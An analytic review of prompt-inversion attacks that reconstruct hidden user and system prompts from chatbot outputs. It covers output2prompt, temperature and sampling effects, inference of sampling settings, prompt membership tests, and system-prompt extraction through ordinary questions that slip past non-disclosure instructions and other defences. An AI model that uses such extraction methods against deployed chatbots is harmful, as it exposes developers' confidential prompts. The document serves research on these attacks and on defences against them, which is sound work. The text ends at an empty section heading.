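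In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues write that output2prompt succeeds more than 75% of the time on new prompt datasets, by the judge's verdicts. Their figures don't support this for user prompts, where the judge accepted 42.3% of guesses on one new collection and 54.6% on the other. Without fine-tuning on the new collections, only system prompts scored above 75%, at 77.2% and 75.9%, and those scores came from a separately trained inverter. The 75.9% represents 22 of 29 prompts, so one more rejection would have lowered it to 72%. The unweighted average across all four new collections is 62.5%. Unnatural Instructions passes 75% after fine-tuning, but by then the inverter has trained on prompts from that collection.

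The examples that Zhang and colleagues print for the two new collections also cast doubt on the size of the drop. Every guess from before fine-tuning opens with "GPT Description:", followed by a paragraph about a specialised chatbot. Zhang and colleagues trained their system-prompt inverter on prompts with that same fixed opening, and several of the guesses run well past the 64-token limit of the user-prompt inverter, so the examples almost certainly came from the system-prompt inverter. If the scores in the table did too, they measure how well an inverter trained on long chatbot descriptions recovers ordinary questions, and a BLEU of 2.5 would be no surprise.

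A later retest gave much higher scores on ShareGPT. Suhail and colleagues retrained output2prompt on outputs from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open chat model, and tested it on 100 ShareGPT prompts. After training only on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, it reached a BLEU of 34.3. Adding 400 ShareGPT prompts raised this to 40.6. Training on the 400 ShareGPT prompts alone gave 33.5, about the same as training on the 30,000 Instructions-2M prompts.

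The gap between 34.3 and 2.5 is too large to be chance, but the experiments differ in more than the inverter's training data. The target models also differ, and Suhail and colleagues used short prompts of around 25 to 30 tokens. Their exact-match rates for output2prompt are again higher than their token F1 scores, so their BLEU may not be standard either. The retest makes it less likely that an inverter trained on Instructions-2M fails completely on ShareGPT, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how well the inverter does.

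Ye and colleagues also compared output2prompt's performance on familiar and unfamiliar prompts using the same target models, giving it only one output per user prompt. With the chat version of Llama-2 7B as the target, its average BLEU was 35.3 and its exact-match rate 4.0% on eight collections for which it had training data. They then applied the trained inverter to four other models from the Llama and Qwen families, using both these collections and Anthropic HH, an unfamiliar set of prompts from Anthropic's work on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

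Across the four models, BLEU ranged from 17.7 to 35.0 on the familiar collections and from 6.0 to 12.4 on Anthropic HH. Each model scored about a third as high on the unfamiliar prompts as on the familiar ones. A second laboratory, using other target models, therefore also found a drop, but a much smaller one than Zhang and colleagues, who reported a fall to less than a tenth. One would expect this difference if Zhang and colleagues' figures came from the wrong inverter.

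## How many outputs are needed, and what temperature does

Zhang and colleagues gave output2prompt 64 outputs for each hidden prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1.5. We can use Bayes' rule to check both choices, because it gives the number of outputs an ideal inverter would need at a given temperature.

### The evidence in one output

Take two candidate prompts, A and B, and suppose that A is the true one. Each output y multiplies the odds of A against B by p(y | A)/p(y | B). With logarithms, the contributions add up instead of multiplying:

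$$\ln(\text{odds after } n \text{ outputs}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(y_i \mid A)}{p(y_i \mid B)}$$

Each term of the sum is the evidence from one output, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An individual output can favour B by chance, but the average over the outputs that A produces is never negative. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

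$$D = \sum_{y} p(y \mid A)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid A)}{p(y \mid B)}$$

After n outputs, the logarithm of the odds has risen by nD on average. Suppose B is a million times as common as A. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the odds reach even after about

$$n \approx \frac{13.8}{D}$$

outputs. That is 28 outputs if D is 0.5, and 276 if D is 0.05. If D is 0, as it is for "3-1" and "1+1" when the target model answers both with a bare "2", no number is enough.

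As an example of the size of D, if A leads the target model to use a telltale phrase in 20% of its outputs, B does so in 2%, and the outputs are otherwise the same, then an output with the phrase multiplies the odds by 10 and an output without it multiplies them by 0.82. On average, this gives D ≈ 0.30, so the odds reach even after about 46 outputs, of which nine or so contain the phrase. Luck matters a lot, though. If only six of the 46 contain the phrase, the odds are still more than 3,000 to one against the true prompt.

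At even odds, A is still as likely to be wrong as right. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A takes another 4.6 nats, which raises the totals to about 37 outputs for D = 0.5 and 368 for D = 0.05.

D is the sum of the average evidence at each token position in a whole output, so a longer output carries more evidence, or at least no less. Cutting answers off after 64 tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did, discards whatever the rest would have revealed. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which studies exact recovery in a setting that includes access to probabilities as well as text, found that inversion gets easier with more output tokens, though with diminishing returns. When the attacker chooses the queries, D also depends on the query, so one good question can provide more evidence than hundreds of repetitions of a bad one.

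### Why scores stopped rising at 64 outputs

Zhang and colleagues trained their inverter on 64 outputs per prompt, then varied the number it received at test time. It worked with fewer outputs without retraining, and 32 were enough to beat logit2text on BLEU. Scores rose up to 64 outputs and then leveled off. Going from 64 to 256 raised BLEU from 56.8 to 57.7, a gain smaller than the standard error of 1.1, while cosine similarity fell from 96.8 to 96.5.

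Some flattening would happen even with an ideal inverter, because some details of a prompt leave less evidence than others. Under the same million-to-one prior, details with a D of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 need about 28, 276 and 2,760 outputs to reach even odds. The first is settled well before 64 outputs, while at 256 the second is still slightly short of even odds and the third is far short of them. The flattening could mean that 64 outputs contain nearly everything there is to know, but an experimenter who stopped at 256 could also be mistaking slow progress for a limit on what the outputs reveal.

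The inverter itself is the more likely cause, though. An ideal inverter can ignore outputs that don't help, so extra outputs should not make its guesses worse. If they had merely stopped adding information, cosine similarity would have levelled off, but it fell slightly. Output2prompt was also never trained on so much input. During training, its decoder drew on at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 vectors for each prompt, and with 256 outputs it drew on up to 16,384. The decoder's attention weights have to sum to one, so a useful vector shares that total with four times as many others.

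Better evidence comes from the inverter that encodes all the outputs jointly. The training-loss curves suggested that joint encoding gained nothing, and one version of the paper gives no further scores. Another version does, and they favour joint encoding:

| Encoding | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output separately | 56.8 | 21.1 | 79.5 | 96.7 |
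| All outputs together | 60.6 | 25.0 | 81.3 | 97.0 |

Zhang and colleagues call joint encoding only slightly better than separate encoding. The gap in BLEU is a little over twice its standard error, but it is four times the gain from 192 extra outputs. They don't state how many outputs the joint version received, but the row for separate encoding matches their main 64-output result. If both versions received 64, the standard inverter's scores level off before it has used all the information in the outputs.

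An inverter can also improve when it gets more input than it trained on. Nazir and colleagues trained a probability-based inverter on 16 steps of generation, and its recovery rate rose by 5 to 27 points when they gave it 32 steps at test time. Their inverter reads probabilities along a single output rather than many separate texts, so the comparison with output2prompt is only an analogy. A direct test would be to train output2prompt on 256 outputs per prompt and see whether the curve still bends at 64, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

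An attacker using this particular inverter would see no improvement beyond 64 outputs. The number of outputs needed to identify a prompt could be lower or far higher, depending on the prompt.

### A worked example of temperature

Temperature changes D, and it can move it in either direction. An invented example of a single token position makes this easier to see. The target model gives an obvious word a probability of 0.9 and a second word 0.09. A third word, which reveals a detail of the prompt, has 0.01. Another 30,000 tokens would be nonsense at this point, and each has a probability of 0.00000001. (These numbers add up to 1.0003, so the calculations below rescale them.)

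Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2 this means taking square roots. The three sensible words get weights of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1. Each nonsense token gets 0.0001, but there are 30,000 of them, so their weights add up to 3 and they now make up 69% of the draws.

The clue's probability is 1.0% at T = 1, 3.5% at T = 1.5 and 2.3% at T = 2. It rises at first because a higher temperature shifts probability away from the obvious word, and then falls because even more of the probability shifts to nonsense tokens. If q is the clue's probability, the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 samples is 1 − (1 − q)⁶⁴.

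| Temperature | Clue appears in 64 samples | Nonsense share of draws | D, rare clue | D, common clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0 | 0.003 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.03% | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 11% | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 77% | 69% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The last two columns show D, the evidence per sample for an ideal inverter. In the "rare clue" column, the rival prompt makes the third word as unlikely as the nonsense tokens and changes nothing else. D is highest at T = 1.5, where overcoming million-to-one odds takes about 48 samples, compared with 108 at T = 1. In the "common clue" column, the rival prompt swaps the probabilities of the first two words. These words already appear often, so extra randomness only makes the prompts harder to tell apart, and D falls at every step, from 4.5 nats to 0.17.

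So the best temperature depends on what the attacker still needs to find out. With a single output, the attacker is unlikely to catch a rare clue at any temperature and must rely on the common ones, which are clearest at low temperature. With 64 outputs, the common clues have already appeared many times, and a higher temperature helps reveal the rarer ones.

At temperature 0, one output is enough to tell two prompts apart if they produce different answers. If they produce the same answer, more outputs won't help.

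The example probably makes high temperatures look better than they are, because it considers only one position. In real text, a nonsense token early in an answer can throw off everything after it, and a trained inverter has to learn to recover the prompt despite those errors.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues got better results with output2prompt at T = 1.5 than at T = 1. With 64 outputs per prompt, BLEU rose from 45.0 to 56.9 and cosine similarity from 94.7 to 96.7. They compared only these two temperatures for user prompts.

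Ye and colleagues found the reverse when the inverter received one output per user prompt. They tested output2prompt and their own inverter, which uses the target model itself to generate the guessed prompt.

| Temperature | BLEU, output2prompt | BLEU, Ye and colleagues' inverter | Exact match, output2prompt | Exact match, Ye and colleagues' inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.6 | 35.4 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
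| 1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Nearly all of the loss comes between T = 1 and T = 2. From 0.5 to 1, both inverters lose about half a point of BLEU, and their exact-match rates rise slightly. The exact-match rates are all multiples of 0.05 before rounding, which suggests a test of 2,000 prompts. Half a point is too small a difference to mean much in a test of that size, so temperature had no clear effect up to 1.

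The worked example predicts this pattern for one output and for 64. However, the two laboratories also sampled differently. Ye and colleagues list two cutoffs in their sampling settings, top-k and top-p, and confirm that their temperature test combined cutoffs of this kind. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step (here, 50). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (here, 0.9). Zhang and colleagues mention no cutoffs.

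In the invented example, the cutoffs would remove both the nonsense and the clue. Suppose the software applies the temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. At T = 1.5, the first two words hold 96% of the probability left after top-k, so top-p drops the third. At T = 2 they hold 92%, and top-p still drops the third. Raising the temperature would only make the model pick the second word instead of the first more often. With cutoffs like these, even an attacker with 64 outputs might gain less from T = 1.5 than Zhang and colleagues did.

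The temperature used in training complicates both experiments. Ye and colleagues sampled their training outputs at T = 1.5, and they describe the temperature test as a test of robustness, so they presumably didn't retrain at each setting. If so, all three rows of the table test the inverter at a temperature it wasn't trained on. But that mismatch alone can't explain the drop at T = 2, because T = 0.5 is further from the training temperature and has the best BLEU. In their ablation tests, the same inverter scored 35.2 BLEU under what seem to be the standard settings, including T = 1.5. If those tests used the same prompts, performance was roughly flat from 0.5 to 1.5 and fell only at higher temperatures, where the outputs no longer resembled the training outputs.

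The doubt is more serious for Zhang and colleagues' result. They don't say whether they trained a new inverter for T = 1 or reused the one trained on outputs at T = 1.5. A reused inverter would have been trained on sets of 64 fairly varied texts and tested on sets of 64 more similar ones, which could account for some of the 12-point gap. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Ye and colleagues' results suggest that an inverter trained at 1.5 works well on text sampled at lower temperatures when given one output at a time. Settling the question would require training one inverter at each temperature and testing each at both, which neither paper reports.

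High temperature also looks weak as a defence. Going from T = 0.5 to T = 2 reduced the BLEU of Ye and colleagues' inverter by about 15%, though they describe the loss under extreme settings as very severe. A provider would make its own answers worse by sampling at T = 2.

### Working out a target's sampling settings

An attacker who wants to train on outputs sampled the same way as the target's has to know the target's sampling settings, which many products don't disclose. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) that sampling cutoffs, which exclude unlikely tokens, can be detected from the output text. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the result of rolling a twenty-sided die, only 14 of the 20 numbers came up.

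To estimate k, the number of allowed next words, they used two prompts that should produce a wide spread of words. One asked for random nouns and the other for random adverbs, and they counted how many different words appeared. They sampled in batches of 100 until both prompts gave the same count and every word seen had appeared at least twice, or until they had 3,200 samples from each. If the k words were equally likely, 2k ln k samples (about 390 for k = 50) would be enough to see them all with high probability. On test systems with k between 1 and 500, the estimates were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average, depending on the model, and were exactly right less than half the time.

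If the noun and adverb counts never agree, the system probably uses top-p, because the number of tokens that top-p keeps changes with the prompt. To estimate p using a reference model, Ippolito and colleagues asked for the month of a visit or the date of an accident, counted the different answers, and added up the reference model's probabilities for that many of its most likely answers. For two sizes of GPT-2, an early open model from OpenAI, the estimate was within 0.05 of the true value in 93% and 82% of cases when the smaller GPT-2 was the reference, but in only 8% and 7% when GPT-3 was. Using four prompts, they estimated ChatGPT's p at 0.74 to 0.86, averaging 0.81, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this. The samples date from December 2022 and January 2023, so the estimate is only of historical interest.

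Temperature is harder to recover. The sampling formula depends only on each score divided by T, so a model whose scores are twice as large, sampled at T = 2, produces exactly the same distribution of text as the original at T = 1, and no number of samples can distinguish the two. The attacker needs a copy of the model, or a good stand-in, to know what its scores should look like. Ippolito and colleagues didn't test their method with temperature. They expect it would still find k, since temperature doesn't change which k tokens are most likely, but they say combining temperature with top-p is trickier.

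They also point out that repeated calls may not be independent. A provider might reuse its random seeds or return a cached answer to a repeated question, which makes the target look as if it is running at temperature 0. An attacker who counts 64 copies of a cached answer as 64 pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, noted that one of the nine providers they examined disclosed a form of caching.

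### Checking a prompt that one already suspects

Prompt membership inference tests whether a chatbot is running a system prompt that the tester already has. A developer might use it to check whether a competitor has copied their prompt. This task is narrower than reconstruction and needs much less evidence than a search among all possible prompts. If two known prompts are equally likely beforehand, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 3 nats of evidence, which is 6 outputs at D = 0.5 or 60 at D = 0.05. Starting from a million to one against, reaching the same odds would take 34 or 336 outputs.

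Those figures are for a developer who can compute the likelihoods. A developer who can't needs more samples, because they have to run the suspected prompt, collect a second set of outputs, and test statistically whether both sets come from the same distribution.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tried a test of this kind on prompts that differed by one sentence. The base system prompt told Llama 3 70B, an open chat model from Meta, to write imaginary book reviews. One variant added a sentence telling the model that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", and another added one telling it that it was the brightest and happiest. The team generated 3,000 reviews with each of the three versions and used a word list and a few rules to score each review's sentiment between −1 and 1.

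Dima and colleagues then compared the versions in pairs with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test compares the share of reviews at or below each possible score in the two sets and finds the largest gap. With 3,000 reviews in each set, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, but with 100 it would have to be about 19 points. They conclude that such changes are detectable, even though an individual review may show no sign of them.

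The change in this experiment was easy to detect because the added sentences were about mood and the researchers measured mood. Someone who didn't know what had changed would have to test many features and set a stricter threshold for each to avoid false alarms. An instruction that rarely takes effect would also be much harder to detect. In a related test, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two OpenAI models and compared mixtures with slightly different proportions. With 22,000 texts in each mixture, they could detect a difference of four percentage points but not a difference of one.

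A test can also use the whole text instead of one chosen feature. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same token. They average this count over pairs within each set and over pairs that span the two sets:

$$\text{distance} = \text{agreement within set 1} + \text{agreement within set 2} - 2 \times \text{agreement between the sets}$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, the distance should be close to zero. With 25 questions and about 10 answers to each, limited to 50 tokens, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model had been compressed or watermarked, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues compared models rather than prompts, so their result gives no figure for system prompts, but it suggests that a few hundred short answers can reveal a fairly subtle change in a model's behaviour. A prompt that sets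 the tone of every answer might be easier to detect than compression, while a rule about refunds would be undetectable unless some questions concerned refunds.

A positive result does not prove that the prompts differ, because these tests react to differences of any kind. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system-prompt changes among the possible causes of a shift in outputs, along with further training, compression and differences in hardware or software. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 behaved differently from the weights Meta had published. A developer who runs the suspected prompt on a clean copy of the model could therefore get a positive result even if the competitor's prompt is identical. A negative result does not prove that the prompts match either, since a different prompt with a small enough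 D would also pass.

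## Recovering system prompts from ordinary questions

Someone who wants to clone a stranger's chatbot doesn't start with the prompt's text, as a developer who suspects a competitor of copying does. They can, however, choose what to ask the chatbot. The system prompt applies to every reply, so new questions can keep revealing more of it. An attacker trying to recover a hidden user prompt has only the answers to one fixed question.

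If two candidate prompts for a recipe assistant differ only in what they say about alcohol, D, the average evidence in one reply, is close to zero for every question about bread. The attacker doesn't know what is in the prompt, and so needs questions that touch on as much of it as possible.

### Four requests and 64 outputs

Zhang and colleagues asked every chatbot for the same four things: 16 short sentences describing itself, 16 example questions a user could ask it, 16 scenarios in which it would be useful, and 16 short sentences comparing it with ChatGPT.

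Any customer might ask these questions, but they are not a random sample. System prompts usually describe a role and set limits on behaviour, and Jiang, Jin and He (2024) point out in *PromptKeeper* that questions like "Describe yourself" are about those things. A chatbot's answer is therefore likely to paraphrase part of its prompt. The comparison with ChatGPT is probably useful because it draws out whatever the prompt adds to a standard assistant.

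The target model was GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.8 instead of the 1.5 used for user prompts. At that setting, 16 separate requests for one sentence of self-description would return many near-copies. In a numbered list, the model generates each item with the earlier ones in its context, and it seldom repeats itself. Suppose a chatbot has 16 features, all equally likely to come up. Sixteen separate answers would cover about ten of them on average, while a list without repeats would cover all 16.

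Lists are also cheaper. Training on 25,000 system prompts takes 100,000 calls at four calls each, compared with 1.92 million for the user-prompt inverter.

The drawback is that items from the same conversation are not independent, so the attacker's 64 outputs amount to only four independent samples. If the first item misdescribes the chatbot, the next 15 may elaborate on the mistake. If the prompt is short, the model may also run out of material before the list ends and have to invent the rest.

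### Scores on synthetic, real and role-play prompts

Zhang and colleagues knew of no large public collection of system prompts, so they made one. They took the names and descriptions of 26,000 custom chatbots, which OpenAI calls GPTs, from the directory GPTs Hunter. For each chatbot, they had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens, beginning with "GPT Description:". They trained a separate output2prompt inverter on 25,000 of these synthetic prompts and kept 1,000 for testing.

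They also tested it on two collections of prompts written by people. The first had 79 English prompts from real GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store, 50 for fine-tuning and 29 for testing. The second, Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, had 153 prompts that assign the model a role such as food critic, 50 for fine-tuning and 103 for testing.

| Test prompts | Fine-tuning examples | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 | Judge's yes |
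|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic GPTs | none | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0 |
| Real GPTs | none | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5 |
| Real GPTs | 50 | 88.8 | 5.6 | 36.3 | 62.1 |
| Role-play prompts | none | 83.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2 |
| Role-play prompts | 50 | 92.0 | 14.7 | 47.9 | 54.5 |

The "real GPTs" were real prompts placed in front of GPT-3.5 through its API. The experiment did not query the store's own apps, which ran on GPT-4. The sample is also tiny. The judge's 65.5% is 19 of 29 prompts. (The 75.9% mentioned earlier comes from another version of the paper.)

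Fine-tuning helped only with the role-play prompts. Many of these open with "I want you to act", and after fine-tuning on 50 examples, the guesses did too. Zhang and colleagues write that cosine similarity increases after fine-tuning, but for real GPTs it fell by 1.1 points, which is within the sampling error. Like the prompts in ShareGPT, real GPT prompts have no common style to learn.

The judge's score fell on role-play prompts while every other score rose. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues print a case in which the judge seems to have erred. The true prompt describes a talent coach who, given a job title, suggests what a curriculum for it should contain and what questions a candidate should be able to answer. The judge accepted the guess made before fine-tuning (cosine 85.7) and rejected the one made after (94.6). Zhang and colleagues then ran all three prompts on one request, for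 a frontend engineer's curriculum and two questions, and got similar answers. But the request spelled out the task, so a model with no system prompt would probably have answered in much the same way. Neither guess mentions a curriculum, so the judge may have been right to reject the second and too lenient in accepting the first.

The inverter also worked on replies from models it hadn't trained on. With 200 synthetic prompts per model, cosine similarity stayed between 97.2 and 98.4. BLEU varied much more: 37.2 for GPT-3.5, 36.7 for Mixtral 8x22B, 30.6 for Llama 3 70B, 20.2 for GPT-4 and 12.6 for Qwen1.5 110B.

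### How much of the guess comes from the template

One model wrote all the synthetic prompts, for both training and testing, in response to one request. They tend to name the GPT, call it "specialized" and "designed to" do something, list its abilities, and end by recommending it to beginners and experts. An inverter that has learned this pattern can produce a plausible guess from only the chatbot's name and subject.

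In one printed example, a role-play prompt asks for an expert in car trouble but doesn't name the expert. The inverter's guess begins with "GPT Description:" and includes the words *The "" is a specialized GPT*, adding an empty slot for a name that the prompt never gave. The guess also correctly mentions lack of oil, power issues and fuel consumption, which must have come from the outputs.

Jiang and colleagues ran a control that helps to separate the two sources. They repeated the four-request attack on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, at a temperature of 1. They then ran it again with no system prompt in place, so that the outputs contained no information about the prompt they were scoring against. These are the results for Mistral:

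| Test prompts | Cosine, prompt in place | Cosine, no prompt | BLEU, prompt in place | BLEU, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic GPTs | 94.4 | 81.6 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| Real GPTs | 91.5 | 83.5 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Role-play prompts | 81.2 | 72.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

For real GPTs, then, a cosine similarity of 83 or 84 is what the inverter scores when there is nothing to find, and the outputs add about eight points. Llama gave almost the same result, 90.9 with the prompt and 83.0 without. (Jiang and colleagues call their error bounds standard errors, but some are too wide for that to be possible on a scale of 0 to 100. They are probably standard deviations, in which case an eight-point gap over 79 prompts is far too large to be chance.)

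The same experiment gives an estimate of how much the template raises the score. Jiang and colleagues also tried 16 adversarial queries, such as requests to repeat or translate the instructions, and scored the replies directly. With no system prompt, Llama's replies to these queries had a cosine similarity of 73.2 to the real GPT prompts, ten points less than the inverter's guesses. For the role-play prompts, Llama's replies scored 73.7 and the inverter's guesses 72.3. So writing in the style of a chatbot's product description seems to add about ten points when the real prompt is written that way, and nothing otherwise.

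With the prompts in place, the adversarial queries and the four ordinary requests had nearly identical cosine scores on Llama for real GPTs, 91.0 and 90.9. Their BLEU scores were 31.0 and 5.4, so asking for the prompt outright recovered far more of its wording, at least from models that comply.

Ordinary requests got past the usual defences. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite suspicious queries left the inverter's cosine score on Llama at 90.9, and adding an instruction not to disclose the prompt only lowered it to 89.0. Jiang and colleagues' own defence uses the target model's probabilities to test each reply for signs of the system prompt, and replaces suspect replies with ones generated from a generic prompt. It brought the score down to 85.0, close to the no-prompt level, but a user who asks an innocent question may get an answer that ignores the product's instructions.

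The no-prompt control still can't measure how far an inverter could get by knowing the subject and the template together, because without a system prompt the inverter has no subject to work from. A better baseline would be to give GPT-3.5 a GPT's name and description from its public listing and have it write a system prompt using Zhang and colleagues' original request. They don't report this test. It might score nearly as well as the inverter on synthetic prompts, because GPT-3.5 wrote all of those prompts this way. They contain only the listing's information and GPT-3.5's elaborations on it, so recovering one doesn't expose a secret. The scores on real GPTs are much better evidence of what an attacker would get, even with only 29 test prompts.

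### Every guess comes back at about the same length

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by having GPT-3.5 write 200 new synthetic prompts at each of three target lengths: 100, 300 and 400 tokens. The inverter had been trained only on prompts of around 200 tokens.

| Average prompt length (tokens) | Average guess length | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
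| 108 | 173 | 24.7 | 67.8 | 97.8 |
| 192 | 182 | 36.7 | 74.5 | 97.8 |
| 277 | 191 | 26.6 | 70.0 | 97.7 |
| 433 | 204 | 14.0 | 61.8 | 97.4 |

The longest prompts were four times as long as the shortest, but the guesses were only 18% longer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as rephrasing long prompts concisely and elaborating on short ones. This also means that a guess's length comes mostly from the training data, so an attacker who gets back 190 tokens learns almost nothing about whether the real prompt has 100 tokens or 400.

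For the 108-token prompts, at least 65 of the 173 tokens in an average guess have no counterpart in the original. For the 433-token prompts, the average guess is less than half as long as the original. Cosine similarity falls by only 0.4 points across the whole range of prompt lengths, so it hardly reflects the added or missing text.

One of the longest prompts describes an adviser on SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces. The guess includes two of the toolkit's features but shortens "@State and @Binding property wrappers" to "property wrappers", replaces UIKit and AppKit with "other frameworks", and omits the advice on navigation. It is still a fair summary, but the original was easy to summarise because the longer prompts cover the same chatbots as the shorter ones, with more words per point. A 200-token guess at a 400-token prompt with 20 separate rules would have to omit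 many of them, and the loss would matter more.

### Instructions that never affect the sampled replies

The real prompts contain many such rules, and the guesses tend to miss them. Under one prompt, a front-end developer GPT must reply in the language of the question and never say that it doesn't know something. The inverter recovered the four technologies the GPT covers and its duty to explain and optimise code, but the guess omitted both rules before and after fine-tuning.

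Another prompt in the collection tells the model to call itself GitHub Copilot, keep its answers short and impersonal, refuse questions that aren't about software, and plan in pseudocode before writing code. The guess includes the name and most of the tasks but none of the rules about style, subject or planning. It adds that Copilot learned from "a vast amount of code repositories", which isn't in the prompt. GPT-3.5 probably knew this about the real product from its training and mentioned it when describing itself.

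None of the four requests would reveal these rules. A rule about off-topic questions affects the output when somebody asks one, and a rule about pseudocode does so when somebody asks for a program. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an email assistant with a 100-word limit. The limit would affect any email the assistant drafts, but none of the four requests is for one.

The extreme case is a prompt Zhang and colleagues imagined, which makes the model a historian until the word "CHANGE" turns it into a futuristic technologist. If the second half of the prompt has no effect until that word appears, D is zero for every query that doesn't contain it.

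Zhang and colleagues say that output2prompt would recover only the historian, but they don't report running the prompt, and D may not be exactly zero in practice. The target model has the whole prompt as input when it answers, so if asked for 16 scenarios in which it would be useful, it might well mention that it can switch to discussing future technology. If one list in 50 did so, the chance of at least one mention would be 8% in four lists and 73% in 64. An attacker could then find a conditional rule by repeating harmless requests, without guessing the trigger. But the inverter would still have to include the rule in its reconstruction. An inverter trained on product descriptions probably had few examples of prompts with trigger words, so it would be likely to ignore the mention.

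A similar problem affects the worked examples that Zhang and colleagues expect their inverter to miss. Replacing one sample translation with another in the same style would barely change any reply, so D between the two versions is close to zero.

Restrictions on the form of the output can affect every reply and still be hard to recover. One role-play prompt tells the model to act as a Python interpreter and return only the code's output. A model that followed this prompt would answer "describe yourself" with an error message. A person would guess the rule at once, but an inverter trained on lists of self-descriptions was not trained on error messages. Another prompt casts the model as an AI trapped in a computer terminal, which must type only commands, never explain itself, and avoid commands that print long web pages. The fine-tuned inverter recovered the trapped AI and its wish to escape,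 but omitted all three restrictions. It also added an instruction to list the files in the current directory, apparently a command the model had typed in its replies.

### Eight outputs per prompt, and the age of the target models

Ye and colleagues repeated the synthetic test with eight queries per system prompt and one output per query. The target was the chat version of Llama-2 7B. They trained output2prompt and their own inverter on 15,000 prompts and tested both on 500.

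| Inverter | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity | Judge's yes | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 21.3 | 49.9 | 91.4 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | 24.3 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 94.2 | 0.4 |

Output2prompt's BLEU of 21.3 is well below the 36.8 in the original experiment. The smaller number of outputs may be one reason, but Ye and colleagues also used a different target model, a higher temperature, fewer training prompts and one training pass instead of three. Their cosine scores also can't be compared with the original 98.1, because they come from a different embedding model.

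The exact-match rate of 0.4% means that two of the 500 prompts were recovered word for word, which is surprising for texts of around 200 tokens when BLEU averages 24. Those two prompts may have been unusually short, or nearly identical to prompts in the training set. The guess for "Senior Companion", a chatbot for elderly people, is more typical. It keeps the name, the empathy and the reminiscing, but leaves out the reminders about appointments and medication and adds conversation about current events.

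All these system-prompt tests used target models from 2024 or earlier. A limited search found no test of text-only inversion on the system prompts of assistants released in 2025 or 2026. Suhail and colleagues, whose inverter dates from July 2026, report results only for short user prompts.

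## Asking a general language model to guess the prompt

Someone who has a chatbot's answer but not the question can paste the answer into another chatbot and ask what the question was. Morris and colleagues did not include this method in their 2023 comparison, where they gave the GPT baselines lists of likely tokens instead of text. The method needs no training set or specialised inverter. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior comes from all the text the general model was trained on, rather than from a few tens of thousands of training prompts.

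### ChatGPT as the reconstructor

In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (February 2024), Sha and Yang Zhang (not the Zhang of output2prompt) built an attack around this kind of guess. They gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a single answer and asked what question could have produced it. One test prompt asked where film-makers find newborn babies, and whether the babies are fake or lent by their mothers. ChatGPT guessed a question about how films and television portray newborn babies, which had the right subject but missed what the person wanted to know.

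ChatGPT's guess also leaves out anything that came before the question, such as a role for the model to play or worked examples. Sha and Zhang tried to recover this with classifiers based on BERT, a small Google model that turns text into vectors, which they trained on ChatGPT's answers to 500 prompts. The first classifier predicts whether the prompt was a plain question, assigned a role or contained examples, and it was right 83% of the time. If the prompt assigned a role, a second classifier picks one of 15, and the attack puts "Assume you are a" and that role in front of ChatGPT's guess. If the prompt contained examples, a third classifier estimates how many there were, and ChatGPT makes up that many. The attack therefore needs some training, but it doesn't need token probabilities or a model trained to write prompts.

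The role classifier was right 73% of the time, but it may not have relied on traces the role left in the answer. ChatGPT had chosen the role to suit each question, so a classifier could often work it out from the subject alone. When Sha and Zhang assigned roles at random, accuracy fell to 8.7%, compared with the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 roles.

Adding the role or the examples made ChatGPT's plain guess better in nine of twelve comparisons and worse in three. The guess worsened most for prompts with examples. When Sha and Zhang ran the guesses through ChatGPT, the answers from the plain guess had a cosine similarity of 71.2 to the original answers, while those from the guess with invented examples had only 52.3. They still count this case as a successful attack.

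ChatGPT seems to have guessed the questions mostly from the content of the answers and less from their exact wording. When Sha and Zhang had it rewrite the answers before the attack, the similarity between the guessed and true questions fell only from 83.2 to 76.4.

DORY, a second method from 2024, also uses a language model to recover its own prompts. Ye and colleagues say it uses uncertainty to remove noise and does poorly on long, complex prompts. Researchers usually compute a model's uncertainty from token probabilities, so DORY may need those as well as the output text.

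### Why five answers are better than one

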